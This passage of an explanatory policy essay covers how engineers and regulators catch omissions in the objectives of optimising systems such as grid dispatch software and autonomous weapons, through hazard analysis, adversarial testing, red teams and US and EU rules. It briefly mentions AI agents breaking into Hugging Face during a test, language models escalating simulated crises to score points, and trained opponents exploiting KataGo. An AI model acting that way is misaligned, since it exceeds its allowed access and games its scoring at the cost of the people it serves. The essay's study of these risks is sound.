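Khattar and colleagues had their robot choose movements at random, with better-scoring ones more likely. When the predictions made the arm respond too strongly, this method raised the share of tasks completed safely from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut the share of runs with a violation from 9.5% to 7.2%. The improvement was smaller when the errors were in the positions of objects, and no single degree of randomness was best for every kind of error.

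Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that limiting optimisation would reduce performance significantly, and doubts that it would be a cost-effective safety measure. This objection is strongest for systems valued for finding unusual solutions, and weaker for a grid operator, who may gain little from the last fraction of a per cent in savings.

Repeated decisions are a more serious problem for both defence and the grid. According to MIRI, ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a human operator uses up a line's safety margin on one day in ten, chosen at random, and the settings that do this are always the cheapest. The operator would use up the margin ten days in a row only once in 10 billion ten-day periods. A 0.1-quantiliser that chooses afresh each day would use it up every day. Choosing a whole ten-day plan at once would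 restore the 1/q bound for the plan, but the operator could not adjust to events during those ten days.

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy distribution of ordinary actions would come from, and warns that adversaries may wait until testing is over to act. The bound compares a quantiliser with ordinary behaviour and assumes that each action does the same harm whoever chooses it. But an attacker who learns that grid software now picks from the cheapest tenth of settings can prepare for those settings. A rival can likewise study which strikes a military system tends to select and plan its retaliation around them.

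## Finding omissions before a system is deployed

Most of the repairs above work only if somebody thinks of the rival or the attacker before the optimiser runs. To find such omissions in time, engineers and militaries can work back from the losses they fear, let an opponent search for weaknesses, write down why they chose an objective, and try a system out before giving it full control. Some of these practices have caught serious flaws, but very little of the evidence concerns missing terms in an objective function. The rules in force rarely cover whether designers intended the right thing, and mostly cover whether the system does what they intended.

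### Working back from unacceptable losses

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In older methods, such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take each component and work out what happens if it breaks. In STPA, they start from a loss and identify which commands could cause it, even if every component works. STPA therefore suits an optimiser with an incomplete objective, which can cause a loss without any component failing.

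The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, divides the work into four steps:

1. List the losses that the people affected would not accept, and the hazards, which are conditions of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what sends commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
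4. Work out why the controller might act in that way.

For the dispatch software in the city with the 100 MW line, the loss is a long blackout, and one hazard is a line so full that a jump in demand would overload it. The diagram shows the software sending settings to power stations and receiving measurements. It also has to show whatever else can change the flow on the line, including the company platforms that switch home batteries and heat pumps. Analysts can identify cyber exposure at this stage by asking, for every arrow on the diagram, who else could send that command.

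For an air-defence system, the losses might be a destroyed base, a friendly aircraft shot down and a wider war. The diagram must then include the rival's government, which observes each strike and commands its own forces. The table gives an example of each kind of unsafe command.

| Problem with the command | Grid optimiser | Air-defence system |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Leaves the line full despite signs of an attack | Does not fire at a missile heading for the base |
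| Given | Fills the line when hijacked appliances could overload it | Strikes launchers across a border when this could widen the war |
| Wrong time | Lowers the flow only after a breaker has disconnected the line | Fires before checking whether the target is a friendly aircraft |
| Wrong duration | Returns to the cheapest setting before the attack is over | Keeps firing after a ceasefire |

Through the fourth step, analysts find what each objective leaves out, which is spare line capacity for the grid optimiser and the rival's response for the air-defence system. They can then add a constraint or a penalty.

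The other three steps depend on the list of losses made in the first. Analysts who list only damage to the base can complete them without ever mentioning escalation. But a list of losses is much shorter than a list of everything people value, and a diplomat or hospital manager can check it without reading a formula.

### How well hazard analysis works

Leveson reports that before the US ballistic missile defence system was deployed, analysts used her approach to look for ways an interceptor could launch by accident. They found so many that fixing them delayed deployment by about six months.

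Leveson also cites a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute, which US utilities fund, in which specialists in several methods analysed the same nuclear plant design. By her account, only the STPA team found the cause of a real incident that the organisers had kept from the analysts. She has an interest in the method's success, and a single incident is a small sample.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman and colleagues, 2019), a more independent study, had less dramatic results. It applied both methods to a system that helps cars avoid collisions. Each method found almost every type of hazard, but FMEA found more component failures, while STPA found more software errors and slightly more faults in how components interact. Organisations that can afford to use both methods therefore have reason to do so.

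None of these studies tested whether STPA finds a term missing from an objective. The missile-defence analysts already knew they were looking for accidental launches. It is reasonable to infer from how STPA works that it would identify a load-altering attack or a wider war, but no experiment has confirmed this.

### Testing against an opponent who adapts

An ordinary test replays past conditions, so it repeats the error of assuming that an opponent won't adapt. To avoid this, testers freeze the system and let a simulated opponent observe its decisions. The opponent has its own goal and a list of possible moves, and it searches for the most damaging response. The testers fix the weaknesses it finds, then train a new opponent against the repaired system.

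If x is the system's decision rule, Y the set of moves open to the opponent and L the loss, the test looks for

max over y in Y of L(x, y).

The difference can be large. In the earlier example with a common and a rare event, an opponent who could choose which event occurred would cause a loss about nine times the optimal design's average.

Experiments with the board game Go are good evidence that such opponents find flaws other tests miss. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person, learned by playing millions of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, which won more than 97% of its games against the program. The opponent did not play Go well, but it led KataGo into serious blunders. In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested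 several defences. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained opponents beat all of them. Passing one round of adaptive testing is therefore weak evidence that a system has no flaws left.

The method also cannot find a response outside Y. If a simulated rival can choose only where to aim its missiles, it will never widen the war, however long the search runs. Testers have to give it political options as well as military ones, such as attacking a third country or closing a shipping lane. They also have to choose its objective. Attacker–defender models of the grid can reasonably assume that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. A government usually wants something else, and as the simulated crises showed, a language model playing a government may escalate because of the game's scoring rules.

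### Independent red teams

A red team is a group of people who play the adversary. They can question the rules of a test, which a simulated opponent normally cannot. To be independent, a red team needs to choose its own scenarios and report to someone who is not responsible for the project's schedule.

A US war game in 2002, Millennium Challenge, shows how much a red team can find and how easily an organisation can set the finding aside. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic eavesdropping, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 American warships in the simulation. Thousands of participants still had training to complete, so the organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. He gave up his command in protest. The rest of the exercise was a poor test of how the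 US force would do against an enemy who acted in ways it didn't expect.

In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warns that an adversary could manipulate an autonomous weapon into killing civilians or friendly troops. The host country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. A test that counted only hits and misses would record a few errors but leave out the adversary's main gain, the loss of US access. Gallego asks whether the Pentagon has assessed this risk, but does not describe a case in which it has happened.

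### Writing down the objective

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Gilbert and colleagues, proposes a written record of what a learning system optimises and why. Designers describe the system's purpose, the objective they chose, the people the system affects and how they will judge its performance. They update the record as the system or its surroundings change, so that a later reviewer can see which assumptions no longer hold.

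A record for the city's dispatch software might contain this entry: "Spare line capacity has no value in the objective. We assume that less than 10 MW of the city's demand accepts remote commands. Review if this changes." Adding 2,000 home batteries of 5 kW each would make that assumption false. The engineer who approves the batteries may never have read the dispatch formula, but could easily check whether the total is still below 10 MW.

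The case for these records rests on expert opinion. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the format with examples but do not measure whether it leads anyone to find an omission. A designer who has never thought of retaliation will not write that the objective ignores it. The records are more useful for omissions that designers made on purpose, perhaps to keep a calculation fast, and that their successors have forgotten.

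### Running beside the existing system

In advisory mode, sometimes called shadow mode, the new system receives live data and produces recommendations, but the old system or a human operator stays in control. Engineers record both sets of decisions and investigate the differences. If the new dispatch software repeatedly recommends using the full capacity of a power line that experienced operators keep partly free, the engineers can ask the operators why.

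Running a system on real inputs with its actions disabled is a good way to find errors in data and classification. If the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had first spent months classifying real allied flights with their launchers disabled, the crews might well have noticed that the classification rules were too broad.

Advisory running is much worse at revealing second-order consequences. If operators choose x₁ while the software recommends x₂, the rival responds to x₁. Engineers who judge the recommendation by that response make the fixed-opponent error, because they are calculating f(x₂, y(x₁)) when deploying the software would produce f(x₂, y(x₂)). For example, an air-defence system could recommend strikes on launchers every day for a year, and the trial would not show whether the strikes would provoke a response, because nobody carried them out.

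Trials are also likely to miss rare events. If a grid suffers a severe disturbance once every 50 years on average, a two-year trial has about a 4% chance of including one. Engineers can insert simulated disturbances into the live data, but only ones they have thought of.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives the new system control over a small area or for a few hours a day. Before each stage, the designers write down what they will measure, what result would justify expansion and what would make them stop. They also keep the old system ready to take over.

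Releasing a system in small stages reveals harm that grows in proportion to the size of the release, but it can hide harm that appears only at scale. A pilot with 1,000 home batteries puts 5 MW under one platform's control, which is too little for an attacker to disturb a national grid. The full release of 100,000 batteries puts 500 MW under its control, so every stage could go well while the danger grows. Staging helps even less with escalation, because one missile unit's strike on a single launcher could start a war.

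Operators also need to prepare for stopping a system. In August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending many unintended orders. Staff removed the new software from the other seven, which made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The cause was a faulty installation rather than a faulty objective, but the case shows that an untested way to stop a system can fail when people need it. Grid operators can practise going back to the old dispatch. A commander can switch off a missile battery, but this will not end a war that its use has already widened.

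The Pentagon plans to choose which autonomous systems to buy in quantity based on their performance. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter of 19 October 2026 from the leaders of the Pentagon's Project Agincourt, who write that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems expand and which end. This should expose weapons that work in theory but not in practice. But if the Pentagon measures performance by targets destroyed, it will favour systems with the same omission as the weapon–target formula, whatever their designers intended.

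### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version the Department of Defense issued in 2023. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. Tests must show that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so the directive clearly requires the kind of testing described above.

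However, the directive covers whether the weapon achieves its purpose, not whether that purpose is complete. It defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". A system that strikes launchers because its formula favours them has not failed by this definition. The strike is also not an "unintended engagement", provided commanders meant the launchers to be targets and the collateral damage was acceptable.

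Before development begins, officials must verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. This is the directive's closest equivalent to a check of the objective, and it lists the weapon's logic for selecting and engaging targets as an example of what officials should consider. The requirement would cover the risk to a school beside a launcher, but not the risk that a rival decides to retaliate. Reviewers could still raise escalation, since the under secretary for policy is one of the approvers and the supporting working group includes the Joint Staff's strategy directorate, but neither list of required checks obliges them to.

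Many defensive systems do not need this senior review. The exemption covers weapons that defend staffed bases against urgent or mass attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. In the interceptor example, a system limited to shooting down missiles would probably qualify, but one that also selected and struck launchers probably would not, because the exemption covers only local defence that intercepts attacks. If so, the boundary is sensible, because adding the option most likely to widen a war would trigger a review.

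The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it is less clear whether it covers software that merely recommends targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where AI that plans operations or proposes courses of action would fall. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Review would then cover the ranking of targets, where a flawed proxy would do much of its harm.

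The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers", but also requires testing and evaluation. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". This definition does not require the objectives to be complete, so a perfectly steerable system could still pursue one that leaves something out.

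Two experienced officials saw little cause for alarm in the memorandum itself. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, found more continuity than change, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, thought that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. He supported moving quickly but called speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen". Gallego worries that the deadline leaves too little time to analyse how changes would affect risks to troops. The existing directive requires rigorous tests of AI systems but lacks specific testing protocols, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and leaves the methods to others.

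A Senate committee has proposed putting the review into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill that the committee finished in June. The draft would require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon to log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators could use the records to see what a system had been optimising, but only after the event. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check how weapons perform against adaptive adversaries, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

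### Rules for power grids

The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems, but it classes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk. Providers of such systems must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Their technical documentation must also state "what the system is designed to optimise for". This is close to a compulsory reward report, although providers do not have to show that the objective is complete. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for this kind of system.

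These duties may not apply to least-cost dispatch. Its purpose is to save money, so it is not obviously a safety component. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as AI also exclude some software that only speeds up established methods of mathematical optimisation, so a conventional dispatch program might fall outside the law, even though its omissions could matter as much as those of a learning system.

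In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, such as those in power stations and pipelines. The guidance advises operators to understand AI's particular risks, judge whether a use justifies them, test and govern the system, and keep people able to step in when it fails. The guidance is voluntary, and none of its four principles is specifically about what the system optimises, though an operator who followed them carefully might well notice a dangerous objective.

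The US government has also tried to assess AI risk across whole industries. An executive order of October 2023 required the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to report on AI risks within 90 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the 17 resulting assessments in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). All 17 identified uses of AI, and 16 fully identified ways to reduce the risks. But only one considered how likely the harms were, and none measured the level of risk, which depends on both how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. GAO points out that without this measure, no agency could fully match its precautions to its risks.

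Like the planner who connects home batteries, such an agency cannot weigh the risk of an attack against the savings. GAO did not say which assessment covered which industry, so its findings do not show how well the energy assessment did.

The template for these assessments divided AI risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI, and failures in design and implementation. An incomplete objective could count as a design failure, but the template described such failures as deficiencies that cause "malfunctions or unintended behavior", and an optimiser that fills a power line to save money is behaving as intended. The agencies responsible for the template improved it in August 2024 and promised to fix the remaining gaps. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, the month the second round of assessments was due. A 2021 law still requires agencies to assess risks to their industries,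 but it does not single out AI.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Reviewers can find an omission and still approve the system if they consider the risk small enough. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have weakened the standards for making that judgement in defence.

Khlaaf and Myers West start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr thought that experts should estimate a risk and democratic institutions should decide whether it is tolerable. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system meets such a limit in a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies use the same term for much vaguer claims,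 such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without a numerical limit or a public decision about what risk is tolerable.

They make a similar complaint about red-teaming, which in AI has come to mean probing a general model for harmful answers. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against requirements for a particular use, and would not accept a general test of vehicles. In the grid simulations, least-cost dispatch withstood much larger changes in demand on one test grid than on another, so a general certificate for the software would mean little.

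Numerical thresholds are harder to apply to the omissions that matter most here. Safety engineers grade protective functions by how often they fail when needed, and the strictest of the four common grades allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. They can run that many on a circuit breaker but not on a crisis between nuclear powers. The grade also applies only to safeguards that exist, so every safeguard in a system could meet it while the system has no block on strikes across a border, because its designers never listed such strikes as a hazard.

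Khlaaf and Myers West also think much of the concern about AI systems undermining their own safeguards is speculative. They wrote in April 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. That attack is a reason to test what an AI system can do as well as how it performs its assigned job. The attack does not weaken their argument that elected governments, not developers, should set the limits for military use.

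### The cost of delay and the limits of imagination

Reviews take time, and soldiers can die while they wait for equipment. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Officials must explain any rejection in writing, and are to grant temporary or conditional approval while the paperwork continues if tests suggest the risk is low or manageable.

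There is a strong case for approving this kind of weapon quickly. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March, and shooting down a drone over one's own base is unlikely to start a war. Temporary approval can also work as a staged release, if somebody monitors the results and can withdraw the approval.

A riskier part of the memo bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves pointless work, but an adversary can create new risk without anyone changing the system. Directive 3000.09 is better on this point for the weapons under its senior review, because a substantial difference in the enemy's expected countermeasures can be a reason for a new review.

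Every method here depends on a list, whether of losses, an opponent's moves or reasons to stop, and other critics doubt that any review can find a harm nobody has imagined. But a precaution can work even if nobody predicted the exact cause of trouble. Spare capacity on a line helps with a storm, a faulty forecast or a hijacked fleet of heat pumps. Operators who can return to the old dispatch within minutes also do not need to predict what will go wrong with the new one.

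Near misses can also add to the lists. A utility that reports a line overloading after an unexplained jump in demand gives every other utility a hazard to look for. The incident log in the Senate draft could do the same for weapons that behave unexpectedly. The log would help less with escalation, because a rival that nearly retaliates has little reason to disclose it.
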